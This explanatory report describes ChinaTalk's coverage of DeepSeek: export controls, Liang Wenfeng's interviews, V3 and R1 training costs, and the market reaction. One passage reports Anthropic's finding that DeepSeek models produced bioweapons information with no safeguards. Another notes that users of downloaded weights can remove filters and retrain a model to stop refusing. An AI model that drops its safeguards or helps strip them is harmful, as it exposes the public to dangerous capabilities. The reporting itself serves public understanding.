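# ChinaTalk's coverage of DeepSeek, November 2024 to February 2025

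## What were ChinaTalk and DeepSeek, and what happened that winter?

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast on China, technology and US-China relations. Jordan Schneider founded and edits it. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab that grew out of a hedge fund. In November 2024, when few people outside the AI field had heard of the lab, ChinaTalk published a translation of a long interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek released a language model, V3, in December and another, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost about a sixth of its market value in a day. ChinaTalk covered these events as they happened, and much of its coverage dealt with whether US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China still made sense.

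### The newsletter and the podcast

Schneider had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater and at Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. ChinaTalk now has a small staff and describes itself as "a hybrid think tank and media outlet". The newsletter runs essays, guest posts and translations from Chinese. It also publishes transcripts of podcast episodes, so several of the DeepSeek interviews exist as both audio and text. The *ChinaTalk* entry in Rephonic, a podcast directory, lists 514 episodes over nine years.

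The size of the readership is less certain. An undated listing on ElevenReader, an app that reads articles aloud, gives the newsletter over 35,000 free subscribers. ChinaTalk tells prospective advertisers that thousands of senior officials and business leaders rely on it, and that half of the podcast's listeners are abroad. These claims are part of a sales pitch, but the guest list lends them some support. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, appeared on the show nine days after Nvidia's fall. Anthropic is also on ChinaTalk's list of past donors. The list is undated, so the donation may have come before or after the interview. It is relevant to judging the coverage because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Amodei has argued publicly for chip controls.

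Lawfare, a US site on national security law, also distributes the podcast, with a notice that it "exercises no editorial control". Its archive of the show includes episodes on Taiwan's elections, Chinese pop music and baijiu, a Chinese spirit. ChinaTalk regularly covered AI and chips well before DeepSeek became news. An early episode in Lawfare's listing is titled "China's Chip Dreams", and in late 2023 Schneider released emergency episodes on President Biden's executive order on AI and on the turmoil at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2024 the newsletter ran articles on how Chinese engineers build censorship into chatbots and on the rules that require them to. By the time DeepSeek became news, Schneider had repeat guests who worked on chips and export policy, and some of them wrote or spoke for ChinaTalk within days.

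### DeepSeek and the fund that paid for it

Liang studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer used machine learning to predict prices, which required Nvidia chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, puts its stock at 100 chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best, by mid-2022. By then High-Flyer had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, held as many such chips.

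Liang began buying chips by the thousand as a side project in 2021, before the US government restricted their sale, according to the Fortune profile *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). A business partner recalled "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a 10,000-chip cluster but could not explain its purpose beyond calling it a game changer.

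In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, High-Flyer announced that it would build large language models. That May, Liang told the Chinese publication Waves that the models had little to do with finance, so High-Flyer had created a separate company, DeepSeek, to make them (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). Other accounts, including *DeepSeek*, a round-up of Chinese coverage (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), date the company's founding to July 2023, but its name and the plan were public by May.

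DeepSeek took no outside money. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge*, Kevin Xu, an investor and former GitHub employee who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued that this was not entirely by choice, because Liang had approached venture capitalists and his stated aim of pure research had put them off. Xu thought the failure to raise money had become an advantage. The lab had no revenue targets, so researchers never had to compete with paying customers for chips, and it ran its own data centre, so its engineers knew the hardware well enough to tune software to it. Writing about High-Flyer, CSIS similarly notes that firms that trade at high speed have always spent heavily on reducing delays in their computers, and that US labs recruit engineers from that industry for the same reason. Xu cautioned that DeepSeek's success was poor evidence about Chinese AI companies in general, because hardly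 any other lab, Chinese or American, was set up like it.

### What the models were, and why chips mattered

AI developers use the word *compute* for the processing power used to train, test and run a model. In training, the developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts that text well. Running the finished model to answer questions is called *inference*. Training attracts most of the attention, but AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute on deployment, or serving finished models, according to an estimate by the AI policy analysts Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang in *DeepSeek*, a guest post published in ChinaTalk on 26 January.

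V3 was a conventional language model. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes it as a largely successful attempt to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4, at a reported training cost low enough to draw notice. V3 got less attention than it might have because the leading labs had already moved on to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the first of these, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1, on top of V3.

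DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. The model tries many chains of steps, and training rewards the ones that end well. Without being shown how to reason, the model gradually learns to break problems up, notice mistakes and backtrack. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, said in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025) that outsiders had long suspected o1 relied on some cleverer, undisclosed technique, but that DeepSeek had shown the plain method was enough. Reasoning models also use more compute at inference, because each answer includes a long stretch of written working.

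DeepSeek also published the weights of its models, so anyone could download them, run them on their own machines and modify them without paying DeepSeek or asking permission. Many writers call this "open source", though *open weights* is more exact. The full V3 model was hard to run because it has 671 billion parameters. The models that Schneider said people could run on a handful of Mac minis were much smaller ones, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, meaning it trained them on R1's outputs.

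### The chip rules up to January 2025

The United States had been trying since 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Its first rule, of 7 October that year, barred chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, each doing part of the computation. The rule stopped sales of the A100 and its upcoming successor, the H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They knew that Nvidia could design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits, but they assumed this would take years.

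Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. CSIS, citing industry sources, reports that the company used those fuses to slow the A100's interconnect while leaving its processing power unchanged. The resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell. Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, a version of the H100 with minor re-engineering. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Heim and Huang judged to perform much like H100s for the lab's purposes. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rule until October 2023.

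The October 2023 revision blocked the A800, the H800 and comparable chips. It did not affect the many chips already in Chinese data centres. Nvidia's sales to China over the preceding year exceeded $9 billion, although that sum includes chips that few people use for AI. Nvidia then released the H20, which met the new limits. It was noticeably weaker for training but still strong at inference, especially on long texts, where memory is more of a bottleneck than raw calculation.

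In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. That made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips. But the H20, which was attractive largely because of its memory, remained on sale, and Heim and Huang wanted Washington to address it too.

The last of these measures, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, set terms for the sale of advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with Singapore among those in the second. One purpose was to hinder smuggling through third countries. Schneider introduced it in *EMERGENCY POD* as "Biden's last export control, for real this time!", a joking reference to an earlier ChinaTalk emergency episode on "Biden's Final Export Controls". Heim and Huang expected the rule to close some gaps if the government could enforce it. They also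 noted that DeepSeek could rent computing power from foreign cloud companies without breaking any export rule, and Schneider added a bracketed note about this to their post.

### From the R1 preview to "DeepSeek and Destiny"

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024. On 27 November, ChinaTalk published *Deepseek*, a translation of Liang's July interview with Waves. In the introduction, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and said the new model had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* index also lists a 9 December piece by Lily Ottinger on the lab's path from hedge fund to model maker.

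DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, when few Western journalists were working. On 12 January ChinaTalk gathered three early responses in "DeepSeek's Edge": Xu on the lab's unusual structure, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on what V3 had really cost, and Ritwik Gupta of Berkeley on why better software might defeat controls on hardware.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Heim and Huang thought the date was "clearly intended" to shake American confidence. Xu disagreed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* episode of 30 January, arguing that a company seeking Western headlines would hardly launch one model the day after Christmas and the next on a day when all the news was about Trump. Neither side had direct evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, but Xu's argument is stronger because the Western press took about a week to notice R1.

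ChinaTalk published its interview with Brundage on 25 January, a day after recording it. Brundage argued that a lab that does well with few chips would still do better with more. The next day, ChinaTalk published a post by Heim and Huang, who argued that the export controls had not yet had time to work.

By Monday, 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, the Nasdaq index 3 percent and the S&P 500 1.8 percent, according to Ma. Al Jazeera's *How did China's DeepSeek outsmart ChatGPT?* put Nvidia's loss at nearly $600 billion; CSIS later put it at more than $600 billion. Constellation Energy, which makes no chips but had gained from data centres' demand for power, fell 20 percent. Matt Sheehan explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that investors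 worried chip companies would sell less if a leading model needed less compute than everyone had believed and demand for AI stayed the same. Sheehan added that cheaper models might instead raise demand. The week before, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend at least $100 billion on data centres.

ChinaTalk then turned to opinion inside China with "The View from China", published on 28 January, which translated notes from a closed-door meeting on 26 January where dozens of Chinese researchers and investors had discussed DeepSeek. Xu's episode of 30 January covered what made the lab work and whether fame would change it, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* essay of 31 January discussed whether open Chinese AI had a future. On 5 February, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei about export controls, distillation and how readily DeepSeek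 produced information about bioweapons.

Later in February, Afra's *DeepSeek and Destiny* described how Chinese internet users had come to treat the lab's success as a sign of *guoyun*, the nation's destiny. Liang stayed silent throughout. On the eve of the Chinese New Year, a fake reply to the destiny talk, modest and stirring, circulated under his name, and many people shared it as genuine. His actual views could be found only in the two interviews he had given Waves before any of this happened.

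## What did Liang Wenfeng say in the translated interviews?

Liang gave his first interview to Waves in May 2023, when DeepSeek had no model of its own. He gave the second in July 2024, two months after the lab released V2, the predecessor of V3. ChinaTalk translated the second interview. It seems never to have published a full version of the first, though it cited that interview in the essay "A Tragedy Foretold?" for Liang's admission that his research had no commercial rationale. Cosmia Nebula translated both interviews into English for the writer Gwern's website, so readers can check ChinaTalk's translation against another.

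### The introduction and the notes

Lily Yu wrote the original article for Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business publication 36Kr. ChinaTalk's byline names Schneider, Angela Shen and four others. They wrote an introduction, kept some Chinese phrases beside the English, and added notes in brackets. In one note, Schneider commented on Liang's story about a young researcher whose idea became a central part of V2. He argued that advances in chip manufacturing take years of industry experience, but that a sharp person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms, and that China has many such people.

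ChinaTalk made two plain errors in the introduction. It repeated a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and called this "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the 10,000 A100s the lab admitted to. That is five times as many chips, and an H100 does roughly three times as many calculations per second as an A100, so even a generous reading gives a factor of about 15, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. ChinaTalk also listed GPT-4 Turbo among the "open weights rivals" that DeepSeek's coding model had beaten, but OpenAI never released that model's weights.

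A translator's note on the word "catfish" is probably wrong too. Waves told Liang that some people called DeepSeek the industry's catfish, and ChinaTalk traced this to a television series, *Blossoms Shanghai*. Nebula links it to a common Chinese saying about a catfish that keeps the other fish in the tank moving, which suits a company that had just forced its rivals to cut prices. Some quotations had also been translated from English into Chinese and back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that DeepSeek employed "inscrutable wizards". Waves translated this into Chinese, and ChinaTalk translated it back as "unfathomable geniuses" in one place and wizards in another.

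### What Liang claimed

Liang said DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He thought it might take two, five or ten years, and he admitted that his own staff disagreed about how to reach it. The lab had bet on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and on language itself. Mathematics and code attracted him because, as in Go, a computer can check the result, so a model can teach itself. R1, which DeepSeek released six months later, was good evidence for the bet on mathematics and code.

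Much of the interview concerned a price war. DeepSeek had launched V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which Waves put at about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Five days later Zhipu AI, another Chinese start-up, cut the price of an entry-level product only. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and the other large companies followed. Liang said he had worked out his costs and added a small margin, and that the reaction astonished him. He believed the big companies were selling at a loss, because their models cost more to run. The low price was less accidental than the price war, since Liang also said that AI should be affordable for everyone.

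Waves asked why a company would publish its innovations when competitors could copy them. Liang answered that secrecy protects a lead only briefly, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned by doing the work and could go on to the next innovation. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and engineers enjoy having others follow them, so open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and helped with recruitment. He reasoned similarly about Nvidia, saying that its chips contain no real secrets but a newcomer needs years to build a team and catch up with the next generation. The argument is coherent for a lab that doesn't need income from its models, and in 2024 High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek.

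In both interviews, Liang said he valued ability over experience. He said nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas, and that its members were new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university. He said the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves." He also said anyone on the team could use the training chips without permission, which outside accounts of the lab later repeated.

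Liang thought Chinese companies had enough money to innovate but lacked confidence. He said that for thirty years they had expected better hardware and software to arrive from abroad every 18 months, and had concentrated on selling applications. To him, the real gap between China and the United States in AI was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited, and a country that only imitated would always be a follower.

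Asked about fundraising, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise capital. He said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. He did not say how many more chips he needed or what he would have done with them.

### The fourfold figure

Liang also estimated that China's best labs might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result, a number later writers used in the argument over export controls. He was explaining why DeepSeek had designed its own model architecture instead of copying Llama, Meta's open model. He said the Chinese labs might be a factor of two behind in model structure and training methods, which would double the computing power they needed. They might also be a factor of two behind in data efficiency, which would double it again because they would have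 to process twice as much training text.

If the best foreign lab can train a model in a month with 1,000 chips, a Chinese lab with weaker architecture and methods would need 2,000 to train it in the same time. If it also has to train on twice as much text, it would need 4,000. Multiplying the two gaps assumes that they are separate. If a better architecture would also let the model learn from less text, Liang counted part of the shortfall twice. He hedged both estimates and offered no measurements.

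The fourfold gap in efficiency therefore comes from methods, and a Chinese lab using its existing methods would have had the same gap however many chips it owned. DeepSeek could close the gap through research alone, and Liang said it was trying to.

In their January guest post, Heim and Huang cited Liang's fourfold figure as DeepSeek's own admission of a compute disadvantage. This is defensible in the sense that a lab that needs more compute for each result is worse off however many chips it owns. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that DeepSeek had a quarter of its rivals' chips because of American rules. The inefficiency Liang described would have compounded any chip shortage. For example, a lab with a tenth of a rival's chips that also needs four times the compute per result is effectively forty times behind. Export controls can cause the chip shortage directly, but they can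 contribute to the inefficiency only indirectly, since a lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and may find good methods more slowly. Liang's estimate was also six months old by then, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 in the meantime.

### Who quoted the translation

ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), a blog post of 31 December, summarised the translation four weeks before Nvidia's shares fell. In the comments under the translation, a former ChinaTalk guest reconsidered a view given on the show in October 2023. The guest had expected China to lag, partly because its AI rules took so much effort to comply with and partly because its entrepreneurs seemed to lack the ambition to build the world's best models. Liang's talk of AGI, and of hiring people who cared more about hard problems than money, sounded to the guest like Silicon Valley.

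Brundage quoted the line about chip bans to Schneider in January as evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips. Telangana Today, an Indian newspaper, printed the passage on originality and imitation in ChinaTalk's exact words, but wrongly dated the interview to November, when the translation came out. ChinaTalk had made the same mistake in "The View from China". The interview took place in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so Liang could not have been responding to that model.

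Other writers quoted Liang from different English versions. Ma used one from the China Academy. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, has Liang declining to make "a quick buck" where ChinaTalk has "a quick profit". MR Online published its own translation, which rendered the catfish as a "disruptor". The Manila Bulletin ran what looks like the same news story as Telangana Today and quoted the 2023 interview in wording that differs from Nebula's. At least four English versions of the 2024 interview circulated, so the number of articles quoting Liang is a poor measure of ChinaTalk's influence.

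### Open source and national pride

In "The View from China", Schneider and three co-writers compared the two interviews and found "a stark shift in tone". In their reading, Liang focused in 2023 on the idealism of giving core innovations away, but by 2024 he was more concerned with showing other Chinese engineers that a domestic team could produce "hardcore innovation".

Liang's emphasis changed between the 2023 and 2024 interviews. In 2023 he talked about curiosity and barely mentioned China's place in the world. He compared buying 10,000 chips to buying a piano for a household that can afford one and has people eager to play it. On open source, he said only that DeepSeek would share most of its results, perhaps alongside a commercial business, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. In 2024 he said that China should contribute to technology instead of "freeriding",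 and that society needed examples of people who succeeded through serious research. He also defended open source more fully and flatly promised that DeepSeek would never go closed. Waves's questions had changed too, from why a hedge fund was building language models to why Chinese companies so rarely invented things.

Kevin Xu gave a reason to doubt that the two motives compete. In a passage that Afra quoted in "DeepSeek and Destiny", Xu described an open-source "zeal" among Chinese engineers, who are delighted when a Silicon Valley company uses their code and will work unpaid to fix its bugs. They know that many Westerners assume Chinese technology is stolen, and by giving their work away they want to prove that China can make something good enough for foreigners to take.

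Afra wrote about the public's talk of *guoyun* (国运), or national destiny, a term that comes from an old belief that a dynasty's fate follows the movements of the heavens. Feng Ji, who created the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, applied the term to DeepSeek, and it spread through headlines and social media. Xi Jinping had used it in 2018, without its astrological meaning, in a speech about scientific reform. Afra thought that after the pandemic lockdowns, during which she went two years without seeing her parents, people wanted a story that gave their hardships a purpose, and she called the talk of destiny "therapeutic". She relied on posts, headlines and her own experience, and one reader living in China replied that there was little sign of new optimism outside technology circles. In the interview, Liang was much drier, attributing China's lack of originality to habit and a stage of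 economic development. He thought this lack would pass as quick profits became harder to find.

### Would open release last, and was it dangerous?

ChinaTalk observed in its introduction that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned neither safety nor the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Waves did not ask about safety, and Liang did not raise it.

Brundage doubted that DeepSeek would keep its promise to stay open. He expected its employees and the Chinese government to question the policy as the models became more capable, and he did not think the world would benefit if every model were open. Schneider agreed. Li Qiang, China's premier, had just invited Liang to a meeting, so officials were now paying attention. China's rules for AI models dealt almost entirely with political content. Schneider pointed out that a model could give approved answers about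 Tiananmen and still help someone cut power to a city, which he thought no government would tolerate for long.

Amodei thought it mattered little whether a model was open. He told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90 percent of its importance as competition, and that customers showed little sign of preferring open weights for their own sake. On security, he said a weak model is harmless whether or not its developer releases it, and he would not want China to get a very powerful one through either theft or publication. He also did not think open weights would help people living under dictatorships, because the state would still have the biggest clusters.

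Later in the interview, though, Amodei proposed sharing AI's benefits with China by renting out access to powerful models, with drug research allowed and questions about hydrogen bombs blocked. That works only if the developer keeps the weights, because users of a downloaded model can remove the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. So it is more accurate to say that he thinks openness matters a great deal once a model is powerful enough to be dangerous. His company also sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

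When Schneider asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether the Chinese lab's models would produce information about bioweapons that a person could not find on Google or easily find in a textbook. DeepSeek's did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, because it had no blocks at all against generating such information. He gave no scores and did not say which DeepSeek model he meant. He did not think current models were truly dangerous in this respect, but said they might be later that year or the next. He urged DeepSeek to take the risk seriously and said he would be glad if it copied Anthropic's safety methods.

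### What Liang told investors in 2026

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors online for about four hours, and in July purported minutes of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed them when Zhang reported their contents in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to Fortune (2026), people familiar with the matter said that Liang had suspended DeepSeek's next funding round, partly out of frustration at the reports. His frustration suggests that the leak was real, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in the minutes is accurate.

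DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. A translated Chinese article in the newsletter Sinocism (2026) said the round broke his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He had promised less than that in the Waves interviews. In 2023 he was talking to possible funders, and in 2024 he ruled out fundraising only in the short term. The South China Morning Post noted that his own contribution lets him keep control of the company.

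His claim that money was never the problem has held up less well. According to the minutes, Liang told investors that the whole funding round would not pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. In the questions and answers that The Low Down translated, he said that DeepSeek, unlike the research lab Bell Labs, had to make money, and that if progress stopped it could survive by selling access to its models. He added that the government "won't give me a single cent", although a state AI fund had put 1 billion yuan into the round.

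Liang has so far kept his word on openness, and Brundage's and Schneider's prediction has not come true. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, published in August 2026, noted that DeepSeek had released every model since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it freely. Liang's language was a little softer than in 2024, at least in paraphrase. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that he told investors the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open. He also gave more strategic reasons, describing restraint as a way to improve DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI and saying that openness had not left the company with less. One line in the transcript refers to "not open-sourcing" as a concession, but Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, flagged it as a possible transcription error because Liang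 defends open source elsewhere in the same meeting.

ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour fundraising call. Investors chose many of the topics, and most founders wouldn't raise those dangers while seeking money. But Liang did say that he wanted each DeepSeek model to help build the next, and that once a model could keep learning, it might develop its own successors. He presented this as the fastest route to AGI.

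## How cheap was DeepSeek's training, and did it mean fewer chips would be needed?

The $5.576 million training cost that alarmed investors came from a calculation in DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The lab trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion. That comes to about 55 days, or 2.66 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one of these chips running for an hour). Later stages of training raised the total to 2.788 million, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

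The price was hypothetical, since by most accounts DeepSeek ran its own machines. The total covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said in the report that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Heim and Huang pointed out that it also excludes staff, data and infrastructure.

Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of even the final training run. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks the figure by estimating the computation required. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 23 percent of what the cluster could in theory have done in 55 days, an unremarkable level of efficiency. Epoch AI concluded that the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this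 design.

### A training run and a year's budget

In January 2025 ChinaTalk excerpted a very different estimate from Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects is separate from Xu's Interconnected. He estimated that a year of running DeepSeek cost "closer to $500M (or even $1B+)". In the full Interconnects post, *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the billion-dollar figure applies only to a lab operating in the United States, and Lambert says he knows little about business costs in China. ChinaTalk's excerpt lacks that qualification, though Lambert may have added it later.

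Both figures can be true because they cover different costs. DeepSeek's figure covers renting 2,048 chips for two months. At the same rate of $2 per chip per hour, $500 million would rent about 28,500 chips for a year. Failed experiments explain little of the gap. Lambert guessed that experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute of the final run, which would cost $11 million to $22 million. Most of the $500 million pays for a large cluster and an expert staff for everything the lab does, including serving users and working on the next model. Repeating the V3 run would have cost about $6 million for a team that already had DeepSeek's methods, code and data, and far more for a team starting without them.

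Lambert's estimate depends heavily on how many chips DeepSeek had, which outsiders disputed. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the lab's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They assumed around 50,000 Hopper chips, which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer's trading business. Notes from the closed-door meeting that the venture capital firm Shixiang hosted on 26 January, translated by ChinaTalk, gave a much lower count of 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. If so, the V3 run used two-thirds of DeepSeek's H800s, and the lab's annual costs were probably well below $500 million.

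### Where the savings came from

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, and most of its parameters belong to small subnetworks called "experts". In each of 58 layers, a routing mechanism picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert handles every token. So although V3 has 671 billion parameters, it does only as much computation per token as a much smaller model.

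Another technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation this store, or cache, grows so large that fetching it takes longer than the calculation. DeepSeek's method compresses the stored results, and the model learns how to compress them during training. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compared V3 with dense models from Alibaba and Meta:

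| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training operations per token | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Alibaba's Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Meta's Llama 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache would take up about 7 gigabytes and Llama's about 52. The smaller cache mainly makes answers cheaper, so it does little to explain why the training figure was as low as $5.6 million.

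DeepSeek also did much of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory and chips can process them faster, but rounding errors may damage the model. Lambert noted that the gain is less than twofold because developers convert only part of the calculation. It is unclear how far ahead of US labs this put DeepSeek. According to the Shixiang notes, US labs used 16 bits, but Patel and colleagues wrote that the leading labs had trained in 8 bits for some time.

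A mixture of experts creates heavy network traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and nearly every token has to travel between them at every layer. The eight chips in a server share a fast link, which Nvidia had slowed on the H800 to satisfy the export rules, and a slower network connects the servers. Epoch AI calculated that just sending tokens to their experts over the slower network would have taken more than 11 of the 55 days of training. With the return trips, and the backward pass in which the model learns from its errors, the traffic could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek's engineers made neighbouring experts more likely to work on the same token, so more traffic used the fast link. They also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate on one batch of data while another was in transit.

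Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 405B, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3. But finding ways to train with fewer chips also takes compute. Heim and Huang argued that DeepSeek probably learned how by trial and error on a large cluster. Patel and colleagues reported that the attention method alone took a team several months to develop.

### An unusual lab

Xu thought DeepSeek found these savings because it had no revenue targets, had its own data centre and was skilled at fitting software to hardware. He told ChinaTalk that it kills progress if a researcher has a hunch in the middle of the night and must wait two weeks for chips to test it. As far as he could see, DeepSeek's researchers didn't have to wait like that.

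In the same conversation, Schneider drew on an essay for ChinaTalk by JS Tan, an MIT doctoral student who had worked in the cloud industry. He described DeepSeek as having about 150 engineers, mostly young, with no performance targets, little hierarchy and no teams competing on the same problem. OpenAI was about that size in 2020. A headhunter said DeepSeek wanted people with at most three to five years' experience, which fits what Liang had told Waves about hiring.

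These explanations are plausible, but outsiders came up with them after the lab had succeeded, and a single case can't show which feature mattered. Xu himself warned against generalizing from DeepSeek. He also guessed that it could keep its structure for another year or two, which was about right, since it took outside money in 2026.

### What R1 added

Brundage told Schneider that R1 had followed OpenAI's o1 by about two months and that DeepSeek had made it with "more or less pure RL", meaning reinforcement learning. The two-month gap fits R1's November preview better than R1, which came out four months after OpenAI introduced o1. "Pure" also better describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained first.

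The lab's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct or whether a program passed its tests. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from V3's base model, trained it first on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

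DeepSeek did not say in January 2025 what this had cost. When it published a revised paper in *Nature* that September, it gave a total of $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours, R1 for 41,000 and the preparation of training data for 5,000. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had, but the two main runs did not require hidden chips, since they used 512 H800s for less than 12 days in all. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about $1 million was about three times too high. It assumed 128 times as many sampled answers per training step as DeepSeek used, but errors in the other direction offset most of the difference.

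The new figure was easy to misunderstand in the same way as the old one, as the CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* shows. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also excludes the cost of earlier experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model.

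### Why the market reacted when it did

V3's training cost had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so the cost alone can't explain the timing. Xu thought the Stargate announcement the week before had drawn attention to DeepSeek by contrast.

Heim and Huang believed DeepSeek had timed R1's release for Trump's inauguration. They compared it to Huawei's launch of a product while Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was visiting China, and noted that results from the R1 preview had been public since November. But the preview was of a lighter model, so those results don't show that DeepSeek had finished R1 and was holding it back. Xu's explanation doesn't require a political motive. Chinese companies try to ship products before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January in 2025, much as American ones do before Christmas.

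### Does cheaper training reduce demand for chips?

The number of chips the world needs depends on how much AI work people want and how much each chip can do. If each chip does four times as much work, the world needs half as many chips when demand for work doubles, but two and a half times as many when demand grows tenfold. DeepSeek's papers were evidence only about how much each chip could do, while the investors who sold Nvidia's shares were also betting on how much work people would want.

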